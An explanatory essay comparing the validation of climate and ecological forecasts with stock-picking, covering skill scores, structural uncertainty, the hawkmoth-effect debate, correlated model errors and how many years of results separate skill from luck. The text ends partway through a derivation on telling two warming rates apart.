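# Why long-run climate and ecological forecasts are hard to validate: a comparison with stock-picking

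## What climate, ecological and stock forecasts predict, and how a prediction is scored

Forecast validation means finding out how much to trust a forecasting method, mainly by comparing its predictions with what later happened. A stock-picker, an investor who chooses shares in the hope of beating the market, can score their predictions at the end of every trading day. A forecast of the global temperature in 2050, or of how many species will survive to 2100, can be scored only once, after governments have built the sea walls, created the nature reserves and set the emission limits that the forecast was supposed to guide.

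Climate modellers, ecologists and stock-pickers also predict different sorts of thing, and the difference matters for how anyone can score them.

### From emissions to temperature

A climate modeller begins by assuming a future path of greenhouse gas emissions, together with other influences such as air pollution and volcanic dust. From these comes the forcing, the change they impose on the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. After that the calculation is mostly bookkeeping of heat. If the forcing is F and the surface has warmed by T degrees, the planet's net gain of energy, N, is roughly

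N = F − λT

where λ is the extra energy the planet radiates to space for each degree of warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used this equation in its 2021 report (with the opposite sign for λ) to define climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide once the climate has settled. When the climate has settled N is zero, so the answer is F divided by λ.

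The oceans make the climate slow to get there. The simplest model that captures the delay has two layers, a thin one for the air and upper ocean at temperature T, and a thick one for the deep ocean at temperature D:

C × (yearly change in T) = F − λT − γ(T − D)

K × (yearly change in D) = γ(T − D)

C and K are the heat capacities of the upper and lower layers, and γ sets how fast heat moves from the upper layer to the lower. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) lists average values that mimic a set of full-scale climate models: C is 7.3, K is 106, γ is 0.73, λ is 1.13, and a doubling of carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 3.45. With these values, if carbon dioxide doubled overnight, the surface would be about 0.4°C warmer after one year, 1.9°C warmer after twenty years and 2.2°C warmer after a century. Warming would then approach 3.05°C over several hundred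 more years. Because the full warming takes so long, climate scientists use a separate figure, the transient climate response, for the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after a steady rise of 1% a year.

Full-scale models do the same accounting on a grid that covers the globe, with equations for winds, currents, clouds and ice, and λ is an output of the calculation rather than an input. They also generate internal variability, which is fluctuations such as El Niño that occur with no change in forcing. Modellers therefore run an ensemble, a set of runs that differ in starting state, parameters or model design, and read the result as a range.

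That range still depends on the emissions assumed. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven emission scenarios for the current round of international climate modelling and declined to assign any of them a probability. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) ran all seven through a simple climate model and reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that central estimates of warming in 2100 range from 1.6°C in the lowest scenario to 3.3°C in the highest. In the medium scenario, which assumes policies stay as they were in 2025, warming passes 2°C around 2050. Its designers warn against treating it as the most likely.

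A projection is a forecast conditional on assumed inputs. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021) distinguishes it from a climate prediction, which starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates what will actually happen. The new scenarios hold volcanic dust at a steady background level from 2033 onwards, so a large eruption in 2049 would make 2050 cooler than projected without showing any fault in the climate model. A projection also cannot be used to tell whether 2050 will be an El Niño year. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2022) explain in *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections* that modellers do not start a projection from the observed state of the ocean, so there is no point in checking it against year-to-year variations.

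### From climate to species

Ecologists use climate models' projections to predict where species will live. In the most common approach, which is statistical, they collect records of where a species lives now, note the temperature and rainfall there, fit a relationship between climate and where the species occurs, and apply it to a map of the projected climate. The predicted range is made up of places whose future climate resembles the species' present one. This method assumes that climate limits where the species lives today, and it also requires an assumption about whether the animals or seeds can reach the new places.

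Other models predict the number of individuals in a population. Next year's population is this year's surviving adults plus the young that survive, and both rates depend on the weather. Small errors in these rates compound quickly. If 80% of adults survive each year and each adult adds an average of 0.25 surviving young, the population grows by 5% a year and more than quadruples in thirty years. If each adult adds only 0.15, the population shrinks by 5% a year and falls to about a fifth of its starting size over the same period.

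Ecologists have often predicted extinctions across a whole region using a rule that the number of species is proportional to the area of habitat raised to a small power, commonly near 0.25. If half the habitat is lost, the rule predicts that about 16% of the species will eventually go extinct. This prediction is hard to validate because the rule sets no date, and a doomed population of long-lived trees may survive for a century.

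An ecological projection therefore depends on every condition assumed in the climate projection it uses, as well as its own. It also starts late because it has to wait for the climate results. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that in the previous modelling round, the work from emission scenarios to final climate runs took from 2015 to 2020. Several of the "future" years had already passed by the time researchers on climate impacts had the results.

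### What a stock-picker forecasts

A stock-picker predicts that certain shares will return more than an index, a basket that stands for the market as a whole. Someone who buys shares in a chipmaker instead of the whole market can make this prediction without knowing where the market will be next year. If the fund gains 9% in a year when the index gains 12%, the picker has failed by three percentage points. A fund that loses 20% in a crash has done well if the index loses 25%. Forecasting the return on the whole market over thirty years, as pension planners must, is a separate job with a separate record.

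A stock-picker's forecast is scored on the year's actual returns even if interest rates differ from what the manager assumed, whereas a climate projection is conditional on assumptions such as future emissions.

### Benchmarks, skill and calibration

The index is an example of a benchmark forecast, the simple rival that a forecast must beat. Weather forecasters use "tomorrow will be like today". Climate forecasters often use the historical average. Skill is how much smaller the forecast's error is than the benchmark's:

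skill = 1 − (model error ÷ benchmark error)

A perfect forecast scores one, a forecast no better than the benchmark scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero. The usual measure of error is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The example here is a hypothetical model that predicts 0.2°C of warming in each of four decades, compared with two benchmark forecasts.

| Decade | Observed warming (°C) | Model | "No change" | "Same as last decade" |
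|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average squared error | | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.015 |

The model's skill is 1 − 0.005/0.045, or 0.89, when the baseline is "no change". The same forecasts have a skill of 0.67 when the baseline is "same as last decade".

A skill score means little unless the reader knows the benchmark, and some benchmarks are too easy to beat. Risbey and colleagues point out that a temperature forecast begun today will almost always beat the average of the past thirty years, because the world is now warmer than that average. If every share rises by a tenth, the index also rises by a tenth, so a stock-picker scored against the index gains no advantage from the shared rise.

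A harder benchmark for climate models to beat would be a straight line extending the recent warming trend. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C a decade. Extending that trend for twenty-five years gives about 2.05°C in 2050, almost the same as Hausfather's calculation for the medium scenario. If the world follows that scenario and warming reaches 2°C in 2050, the models will have been right but will have shown almost no skill relative to the straight line.

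Skill also belongs to a forecasting system and not to any one forecast. To show where it comes from, Risbey and colleagues built a toy model of global temperature and made 150 forecasts with it, each twenty years long, scoring them against mock observations from the same model. Forecasts that began from the right starting state, with no change in forcing, beat the historical average for about five years and then lost all their skill. Projections with steady forcing and a random starting state did the reverse: they had no skill at first and gained it as the warming built up. Even with 150 trials the scores were visibly noisy. Real climate projections offer nothing like 150 trials. (How many years of results a fair test needs is a calculation for later.)

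Forecasts that give probabilities also need to be checked for calibration, which means that about 90% of the events given a 90% chance should happen. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days are more likely to be wet.

Any of these scores can overstate the skill of a model that was built, tuned or chosen using the data it is scored on. An out-of-sample test guards against this by using data that played no part in those steps. Waiting for the future is the surest way to get such data. The substitutes are the hindcast, which runs a climate or ecological model over a past period with a known outcome, and the backtest, which applies a trading rule to old prices. In both cases, the modeller usually knew roughly what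 had happened.

### Weather-like and climate-like tasks

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, divide forecasting problems by whether it is practical to wait for the outcomes. In a "weather-like" task, the outcome is known long before the model is retired, and the same system makes the forecast repeatedly. A weather model that runs every six hours for five years produces about 7,300 forecasts to compare with outcomes. Forecasting the closing price of oil or of a currency is also weather-like. In a "climate-like" task, the lead time may be far longer than the model's life, or the question may come up only once. Their examples include the hottest day of 2099 in an Oxford college quadrangle and the fate of the euro if Greece were to leave it.

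They also class year-ahead forecasts of economic output as climate-like, because the economy may change so much before the same question comes up again that forecasters will be using a different model. The fewer comparable outcomes arrive while a model is still in use, the more climate-like its forecasts are, and lead time is only one factor in how many arrive.

| Forecast | Wait for the answer | Separate answers in 30 years | A reasonable benchmark |
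|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's weather | 1 day | about 11,000 | the average for the date |
| A fund's one-year return above the index | 1 year | 30 | the index |
| The market's 30-year return | 30 years | 1 | the historical average return |
| Global temperature in 2050 | 24 years | 1 | the recent trend, extended |
| Extinctions by 2100 | 74 years | 0 | the recent extinction rate |

Forecasts of one-year stock returns are harder to check than weather forecasts but easier to check than climate forecasts. Thirty years provide only thirty annual results, and the market of 2056 will have different companies in it. But hundreds of managers make these forecasts at the same time, and each year's results arrive while most of them are still in business. Forecasts of thirty-year market returns are much more like climate forecasts. A century of share prices contains only three non-overlapping thirty-year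 periods, so people who plan pensions around such forecasts have nearly as little evidence as climate modellers.

The years before 2050 carry information about the 2050 temperature, so it is slightly less isolated than the table suggests. In *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025) used a two-layer model like the one above to simulate temperature and ocean-heat readings from 2020 to 2050. Those readings narrowed the 5–95% range of a projection for 2100 from 1.6°C to about 0.5°C. By 2100 they could recover the transient climate response almost exactly, whatever its true value. Climate sensitivity was harder to estimate. When they set it at a high 5°C, their estimate after observations through the end of the century was still about 16% off, with a range 2.9°C wide, because most of the deep ocean's warming had not yet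 appeared. These are best-case results, because they used the same kind of model to simulate the readings and to learn from them. The results therefore leave out structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right equations.

When outcomes will come too late to test a forecast, Thompson and Smith think expert judgement is the only way to decide how far to believe the model. They cite the 2013 assessment in which the IPCC took the range that held 90% of the climate models' results for 2100 and gave the real temperature only about a two-in-three chance of falling within it. The IPCC could not calculate that discount from past performance because there was no long record of century-ahead projections. Risbey and colleagues are slightly less pessimistic, since climate modellers have been publishing projections for some decades and some of the early ones can now be checked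 against observations.

A forecast can be easy to score and still very hard to get right, as stock-picking is. Investors as a group own the whole market, so before fees their average return is the market's, and one investor can beat the index only if others fall short of it. Prices also react to forecasts. When enough people decide that a share is cheap, they buy it, which raises the price until the share is no longer cheap. A forecast of the weather on this date next year is also easy to score, since anyone can check it in twelve months, but Thompson and Smith note that today's weather models, run that far ahead, are less informative than the historical average for the date.

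Global temperature is easier to predict than stock prices, but the forecasts take much longer to check. The energy balance determines the direction of change under continued emissions and narrows the range of its size, and the atmosphere does not react to forecasts as traders do. Extinctions by 2100 are hard to predict because an error in a birth rate compounds every year, and hard to check because no ecologist working today is likely to see the final count.

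## Structural uncertainty, and why agreement with data does not prove a model right

If the global temperature in 2050 matches a projection published today, the model behind that projection could still have the wrong equations. It could have reached the right number by luck, or because two errors cancelled out. Better measurements of the model's parameters will not remove this structural uncertainty, because no choice of parameter values can correct an equation that has the wrong form.

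### The argument against "validated" models

In the early 1990s the United States was considering burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Its Department of Energy defined validating a computer model as determining that the model reflects how the real world behaves. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can determine this for any model of a natural system.

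They start from the fact that natural systems are open. Arithmetic is closed because the definitions of the numbers alone settle whether 2 + 2 = 4. A groundwater model, by contrast, depends on how easily water moves through every block of rock under the site, and hydrologists can measure only some of those blocks. Drilling everywhere would not help, since the holes could change how the water flows. Every prediction therefore rests on a main theory plus many supporting assumptions, and when it fails there is often no simple way to tell which of them is wrong.

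In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, a later chapter on ecosystem models, Oreskes gives the example of Copernicus. If the Earth goes round the sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly between summer and winter. Astronomers looked for the shift and did not find it, and many rejected the theory. The theory was right, but the astronomers had assumed that the stars were far closer than they are, and their instruments were too crude to detect so small a shift.

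A prediction that succeeds raises a worse problem, because more than one model can produce it. The two-layer climate model described earlier can illustrate this. While forcing rises steadily and the deep ocean has hardly warmed, that model reduces to

T ≈ F ÷ (λ + γ)

The two hypothetical models below both use a γ of 0.73 but assume different values for the cooling effect of air pollution, which scientists know less precisely than the warming effect of greenhouse gases.

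| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas forcing today (watts per square metre) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Air pollution forcing today | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| λ | 1.27 | 0.77 |
| Warming so far | 1.4°C | 1.4°C |
| Later warming, with greenhouse gas forcing of 5 and clean air | 2.5°C | 3.3°C |
| Climate sensitivity | 2.7°C | 4.5°C |

Both models match the warming so far. Measurements of the heat entering the ocean would not distinguish them either, because N = F − λT comes to about 1.0 watt per square metre in each. At least one of the models is wrong, but its wrong value for pollution offsets its wrong value for λ, so the error will show only when pollution falls. These models differ only in their parameter values, and models with different equations can match past data in even more ways.

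Oreskes and colleagues illustrate the logical point with a promise: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." A visitor who finds the author at home revising cannot conclude that it is raining, since the author may have decided to work despite good weather. Concluding that a model is true because its predictions came true is the same mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues prefer to speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees. More numerous and more varied successes make it more probable that a model is sound, but never certain.

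Groundwater forecasts provide some evidence that a good fit to the past can mislead. A review looked at five studies in which hydrologists had checked models' forecasts years after publication, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some modellers had misunderstood the underground system, and others had failed to foresee a change in conditions. Several had tuned their models to records too short to cover the natural range. Five studies are a small sample, though, and the global energy balance does not constrain groundwater models as it does climate models.

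The 1994 argument is logically sound, but it is too general to explain why climate forecasts are harder to trust than others. It applies equally to a weather model or to a fund manager's theory about why cheap shares do well. The manager's theory doesn't have to be true, because investors can judge the picks by their returns. Climate modellers have far fewer results to show, so trust in their forecasts depends more on whether the model's contents are believable.

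Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox" in which each process that modellers add brings the model closer to nature, but also adds parameters that they must measure and makes it harder to know what a successful test has shown. She cites a 1973 analysis of models that track radioactive material through ecosystems. Adding variables reduced the bias from any one of them, but the measurement errors accumulated and the predictions became more uncertain.

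### Adequate for what?

In 2009, the philosopher Wendy Parker argued that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose. This is a more modest standard than truth, which she argued most purposes do not require. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, adopts this view, noting that a climate model is meant to represent only the aspects of the climate that matter for its purpose.

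The purpose has to be specific, because a model could be good at estimating global warming in 2050 to within 0.3°C, given the emissions, but bad at estimating the change in summer rainfall over Catalonia. In her book *Climate Science*, Parker (2024) treats three questions separately: how much the Earth is warming, what is causing it, and what the future climate will be. Success on one does not guarantee success on the others.

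Under this standard, a match with past data counts in a model's favour only if an inadequate model would probably have failed to match. Whether the difference between Models A and B matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. Suppose greenhouse gas forcing rises from 3.5 to 4 while pollution stays the same. Model A then gives 1.65°C of warming and Model B gives 1.73°C, so it hardly matters which one is right for a forecast one or two decades ahead. It matters a great deal when forecasting a world with clean air, but the match with past warming does not show which one is right.

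By Parker's standard, a model can be adequate for a particular purpose even if, like all models, it is false. But forecasts for 2100 can't be checked against observations until then, so scientists who think a model is adequate for predicting that climate have to argue from the physics and from the model's record on related tasks.

### A pond and a nearly perfect model

How close to the truth do a model's equations have to be? Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that for some purposes even a tiny error is too much. Their example is an imaginary pond of fast-breeding fish. The density of fish, r, is a fraction of the most the pond can hold, so it lies between zero and one. A forecaster predicts it with a well-known equation, the logistic map:

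next week's r = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule is slightly different:

next week's r = (1 − ε) × 4r(1 − r) + ε × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

with ε set at 0.1. If u stands for r(1 − r), the forecaster's rule is 4u and the true rule simplifies to 3.92u + 0.32u². Over a single week the two never differ by more than 0.005, or half of one per cent of the pond's capacity. Starting from a density of 0.3, they give the following results.

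| Week | Forecast density | True density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

By week 10, the forecaster expects a nearly empty pond, but it is a third full. In this chaotic system, a small difference roughly doubles each week on average, and the wrong equation adds a new difference every week.

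Weather forecasters deal with chaos by running an ensemble from many slightly different starting states and reading the results as odds. Frigg and colleagues did the same for their forecaster. They chose 1,024 starting densities consistent with the true one, ran each under both the true rule and the forecaster's, and counted how many ended up in each of 32 equal bins. The ensemble run under the true rule gave the best odds possible without knowing the exact starting density. The forecaster's ensemble overlapped with it fairly well at weeks 2 and 4, but by week 8 the two were almost completely separate, so the forecaster was giving high odds to densities that would not occur.

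One unlucky starting point could have produced this result, so they repeated the experiment with 2,048 different starting points. At week 8 the forecaster's odds were in line with the true odds in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first experiment.

Even the week-4 forecast, which looked good, was not a safe basis for setting betting odds. The forecaster opens a casino that takes bets on the density four weeks ahead, at odds based on the model. Nine gamblers with £1,000 each and no inside knowledge follow fixed rules, such as betting a tenth of their money on every outcome to which the casino gives a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have multiplied their money at least tenfold. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game from 2,048 starting points, most of the casinos failed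 within a few rounds and none lasted beyond about 40. The forecaster could stay in business by treating every outcome as having at least a one-in-five chance, but the values used to set the odds would then add up to more than one, so they would no longer be probabilities.

A slight error in the structure of a nonlinear model can ruin its probability forecasts, a danger they call the hawkmoth effect. In the related butterfly effect, a slight error in the starting state ruins a single forecast. They consider the hawkmoth effect more serious because an ensemble can represent uncertainty about the starting state, but no comparable remedy exists for uncertainty about the equations.

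The casino's owner would discover the problem quickly, since the losses would begin within weeks, but an insurer that sets today's premiums from modelled flood risks for the 2080s would have no such warning.

### How far the hawkmoth argument reaches

To extend the argument beyond the pond, which is a very simple system, Frigg and colleagues use a mathematical property called structural stability. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour the same, so that one could bend and stretch a map of all its possible paths into the map for the altered system. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale proved that some systems cannot be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues conclude that modellers should assume their models lack this stability unless they can show otherwise. They acknowledge that nobody has proved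 that probability forecasts from a structurally unstable system must drift away from the truth.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have attacked the argument. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat it as an argument by analogy and look for ways real models differ from the pond. Winsberg, Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas later concentrated on the mathematics. They accept that model error sometimes destroys skill faster than ordinary chaos does, but they were not convinced by attempts to prove that this is common. Structural stability concerns the overall pattern of a system's paths, not how fast errors grow, so they think modellers have to judge the danger case by case.

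A model's structural stability does not determine how well it predicts the near future. A frictionless pendulum swings forever, but one with even the slightest friction eventually comes to rest. The frictionless equation is therefore structurally unstable, yet it predicts the next few swings very well. Conversely, some chaotic systems are structurally stable, but two slightly different versions of one still diverge quickly from the same starting point.

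Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. Their restated claim is that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, then structural error limits, in principle, how well the model can produce probabilities fit for decisions. The pendulum is compatible with this claim, since forecasts of it do eventually go wrong. But people who make decisions need to know how soon the forecasts go wrong and by how much, and they can't learn that from a limit in principle.

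Lam finds that the two sides are closer than they sound, since both accept that structural error is a real worry in some cases and differ mainly over how many. Lam thinks stability is worth investigating, but notes that rigorous results are extremely difficult to obtain for anything as complicated as a climate model, and that Smale's theorem allows whole classes of climate models to be stable. Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, argues that the analogy with chaos does not matter, because something like chaos is neither necessary nor sufficient for small errors in a model's equations to produce badly wrong results.

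Winsberg and his co-authors have the better argument about the burden of proof, because a theorem about what can happen in some dynamical systems is weak evidence about warming in 2050. But the pond example shows that an ensemble run with one set of equations can give high probability to wrong outcomes, and a modeller who publishes detailed probabilities should explain why their ensemble does not.

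### Global averages and local detail

Climate modellers have a fairly good explanation for why the global average temperature may still be predictable. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2005) points out that weather models diverge from the real atmosphere within days, however accurately they start. This need not prevent climate prediction, because climate is the statistics of weather over a suitable period and perhaps a suitable area. The pond example partly supports this. At weeks 16 and 32, the forecaster's distribution and the true one had begun to look alike again because both were settling towards the system's long-run average behaviour. Frigg and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees this in other systems, and that a climate under changing forcing has no fixed long-run behaviour to settle towards.

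The energy balance gives another reason for confidence, which the pond lacks. If the true λ were 10% smaller than the two-layer model's 1.13, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would be 3.39°C instead of 3.05°C. The final error would be only about a tenth, and the forecast would still broadly hold, because a warmer planet radiates more heat, which pulls the temperature back towards balance. This argument assumes that the real planet responds about as smoothly as the model does. An abrupt change in ocean circulation or cloud cover would break that assumption, and most of the structural uncertainty about the global average comes from the possibility of such a change.

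Local forecasts are much less protected from structural error. Rainfall in one valley depends on where storms go, and a shift of a few hundred kilometres in their usual path can turn a forecast of wetter winters into one of drier winters without changing the global energy balance. The hawkmoth argument was originally directed at this kind of local detail. The United Kingdom's official 2009 climate projections, UKCP09, gave detailed probabilities across the country out to the 2090s, including one for the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. Frigg and colleagues think structural error makes it unsafe to use probabilities this detailed. They also say their criticism casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, for which the evidence comes from basic physics and observation.

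### Where the spread in projections comes from

The climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton published what became the usual way of dividing up projection uncertainty in 2009. They took runs from 15 climate models under three emission scenarios and fitted a smooth curve to each run. Fluctuations around the curves gave them internal variability. Differences between the models' curves within a scenario gave them model uncertainty. To get scenario uncertainty, they averaged the models and compared one scenario with another. They treated the three sources as independent, so the variances add:

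total variance = internal variability + model uncertainty + scenario uncertainty

If the three standard deviations are 0.1°C, 0.3°C and 0.4°C, for instance, the total is the square root of 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.51°C.

For the global average, they found that internal variability matters most in the first years of a projection, differences between models matter most for the next few decades, and the choice of emission scenario matters most by the end of the century. In a smaller area, such as the British Isles, internal variability is larger and stays important for longer. In a later paper on regional rainfall, the scenario mattered much less than internal variability and differences between models, even late in the century.

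The first decade of a projection is a poor test of the model because much of the early spread is internal variability. Later, the models differ more, but the world may not have followed any of the scenarios the models used. The first problem is severe when judging fund managers, because luck outweighs skill in most single years, but the second doesn't arise.

The total does not include all the uncertainty. The scenario part depends on which scenarios modellers ran, because they have not assigned probabilities to them. The model part measures only how far the models differ from one another, so if they all leave out the same process, the error they share does not add to the spread.

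### Why the spread of models is not a set of odds

If 27 of 30 climate models give more than 2°C of warming, that does not mean the chance of more than 2°C is 90%, because the models were not drawn at random from a population centred on the truth.

Climate models share origins. Research centres borrow ocean or atmosphere code from one another, some centres submit several versions of the same model to comparison projects, and nearly all modellers read the same papers and rely on the same observations. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared the errors of 24 models in reproducing the climate of the twentieth century and estimated that the 24 were equivalent to only about eight independent models.

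Shared errors limit what averaging can achieve. If each model's error has a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of n models has an error of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If each model's error has a standard deviation of s, the average error of 24 independent models has a standard deviation of 0.20s. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.72s, and adding more such models can't bring it below 0.71s. An investor who asks 24 analysts for their opinion of a share has the same problem if the analysts all trained at the same bank.

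Writing every model from scratch would remove some of this dependence, but it would not turn the models' spread into probabilities. Frigg and colleagues considered whether a forecaster could escape the hawkmoth effect by giving every possible model a probability and averaging the results. That would require a complete list of possible climate models, which nobody can draw up, and it is unclear whether such a collection can even be defined mathematically. If it could, it would contain infinitely many models, with no obvious way to weight them. Research centres have built only the models they had the money and ideas for, and there may not be a perfect one among them. This is one reason the IPCC has sometimes used judgement to widen the models' range.

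Some philosophers conclude that climate models show only what could happen, not how likely it is. Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, objects that this view is poorly motivated, conflicts with successful practice in climate science, and leaves no way to correct for known biases. The last objection is strong. If scientists learn that a group of models has been warming too fast compared with observations, they should take that group's highest projections less seriously, and a bare list of possibilities gives them no way to do that. So it is reasonable to use the spread of projections as evidence when setting a probability. But the probability also depends on a judgement about what the models have in common and what they leave out, and forecasters should state that judgement openly. Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, argue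 that doing so would make climate models more useful for policy.

### Conditions nobody has observed

Long-range forecasters also have to apply their models to conditions outside those the models were built on. Oreskes and colleagues give two reasons why a model that fits the past may fail later. An error too small to affect the fit to a few decades of data can grow large over a much longer period, and the system itself may change. Continued emissions make a change in the climate system almost certain. Human-induced warming had reached 1.37°C by 2025, so almost all thermometer records come from a cooler planet than the one modellers are trying to describe.

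Some parts of a climate model are more likely than others to stay accurate in a warmer climate. Energy is conserved at any temperature, and carbon dioxide absorbs heat by the same physics in a warmer atmosphere. But most clouds are far smaller than a global model's grid squares, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas, which they adjust to match the clouds of the recent past. These formulas may be wrong for clouds in a world 3°C warmer, even if they work for today's.

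Ecologists have fewer physical laws to rely on. In the population described earlier, 80% of adults survive each year and each adult adds 0.25 surviving young. Ecologists might have studied this population at temperatures up to 18°C and found that each extra degree reduced the number of young by 0.01 per adult. If that continues, each adult will add 0.21 young at 22°C, and the population will grow by 1% a year. But the species might have a threshold at 20°C, above which each degree reduces the number by 0.05. Then each adult would add only 0.13 young at 22°C, and the population would shrink by 7% a year. Both models fit the observations up to 18°C equally well, but over thirty years at 22°C, the population grows by a third in the first model and falls to about a ninth of its size in the second.

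Stock-pickers also work in conditions nobody has seen before, since markets gain new companies and rules, and other investors copy whatever has worked. If a relationship that held for twenty years disappears, their returns begin to fall within a year or two, while there is still time to change the method. An ecologist who has missed the threshold at 20°C will find out when the water or air reaches that temperature, and by then the population may already be shrinking.

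## How many years of results it takes to tell skill from luck

Luck usually hides a stock-picker's skill over a single year, and internal variability can hide a climate model's skill over a decade. The time needed to detect skill depends on the size of its effect relative to the noise and on the number of separate results each year.

### A stock-picker's record

Investors measure a manager's consistency with the information ratio, which is the average yearly return above the index divided by the yearly standard deviation of that excess. A manager who beats the index by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, has a ratio of 0.5. In *The Future of Investment Management*, Kahn (2018) puts the typical manager's ratio before expenses at zero and the cutoff for the top quarter at 0.5.

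After n years, the standard error of this manager's average (its typical distance from the true long-run figure) is 4% ÷ √n. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error, so

t = information ratio × √years

Researchers usually take a t-statistic of 2 as a sign of more than luck, since a manager with no skill has only about a 2.3% chance of reaching it. A manager whose ratio of average excess return to volatility is 0.5 needs 16 years to reach that level, and one with a ratio of 0.2 needs 100. Price Action Lab's *Track Record Length For Determining Fund Manager Skill* works through a similar example from the finance professor Kenneth French, in which a manager with an average excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20% needs 64 years.

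These figures assume that skill stays constant and that each year's luck is independent of the last. They are also optimistic. After 16 years, a manager with a ratio of 0.5 has an expected t of 2, so about half of such managers will still be below 2. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998), a study of atmospheric data, required an effect of 3.3 standard errors for a 90% chance of detecting it. By that standard, the same manager needs 44 years of results.

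Scoring the fund daily instead of yearly doesn't reduce the number of years needed to tell skill from luck. With 250 trading days a year, the average daily excess return is 250 times smaller than the yearly one, while its standard deviation is only about 16 times smaller. The 250 times as many results exactly offset this difference, so t is the same.

### Independent bets

More separate decisions do shorten it. In 1989 Richard Grinold published a relation that Kahn and others call the fundamental law of active management:

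information ratio ≈ forecast correlation × √(independent bets a year)

The forecast correlation is the correlation between the returns a manager predicts and the returns that follow. Kahn calls 0.05 good and 0.10 great. A manager with a correlation of 0.05 predicts the direction correctly 51.6% of the time. With 400 independent bets a year, that manager has an information ratio of 0.05 × √400 = 1, so the t-statistic reaches 2 in four years.

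Kahn illustrates the relation with an American roulette wheel, on which the casino wins 52.6% of bets on even numbers. If the players stake $2.5 million on one spin, the casino has a 47.4% chance of losing that amount. If they spread the money over 100,000 spins, the casino is almost certain to keep about 5% of it.

Kahn also compares a stock-picker with a market timer, who forecasts the whole market. The stock-picker makes 2,000 bets a year with a forecast correlation of 0.05, while the timer makes only four with a correlation of 0.10. After allowing for limits on how fully each can act on the forecasts, Kahn gets information ratios of 0.78 and 0.12. The stock-picker would therefore reach a t-statistic of 2 in under seven years, while the timer would take about 278, even though the timer is twice as good at forecasting. People who forecast global temperature also have too few results to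 show skill quickly.

Few bets are truly independent, though. By the same arithmetic as for climate models with shared errors, n bets whose results have a correlation of ρ are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of just 0.01, 400 bets are worth 80, and the four-year wait becomes twenty. Skill may also vary over time. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes dividing the average forecast correlation by its own standard deviation instead of counting bets. If a manager's correlation averages 0.05 but varies by 0.10 from year to year, the information ratio is 0.5 however many shares they pick.

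### Chance winners

Among 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 will have a t-statistic above 2. An investor who looks only at the winners can't tell these lucky managers from skilled ones. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 have a ratio of 0.5 and the other 950 have no skill. After 16 years, about 25 of the skilled managers and 22 of the others will have a t-statistic above 2, so a manager in that group has about a 53% chance of being skilled. If half of the 1,000 were skilled, the chance would be about 96%.

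Testing many strategies can also make luck look like skill. Kahn calculates a 64% chance that at least one of 20 worthless strategies reaches a t-statistic of 2 in either direction. For gains alone, the chance is 37%. Climate models can also match observations by luck. The blog Science of Doom gives a hypothetical example in which one model reproduces an El Niño starting in 1998 and ten others start theirs in different years. If El Niños begin more or less at random, the match is no reason to prefer the first model, and some of the other ten may be better.

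### Telling two rates of warming apart

Suppose one climate model projects 0.20°C of warming a decade and another projects 0.25°C. A climate scientist fits a straight line to n yearly global temperatures, which scatter around the line with a standard deviation of σ. If the scatter is independent from year to year, the variance of the fitted trend is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the years from the middle of the record. That sum is (n³ − n) ÷ 12, so

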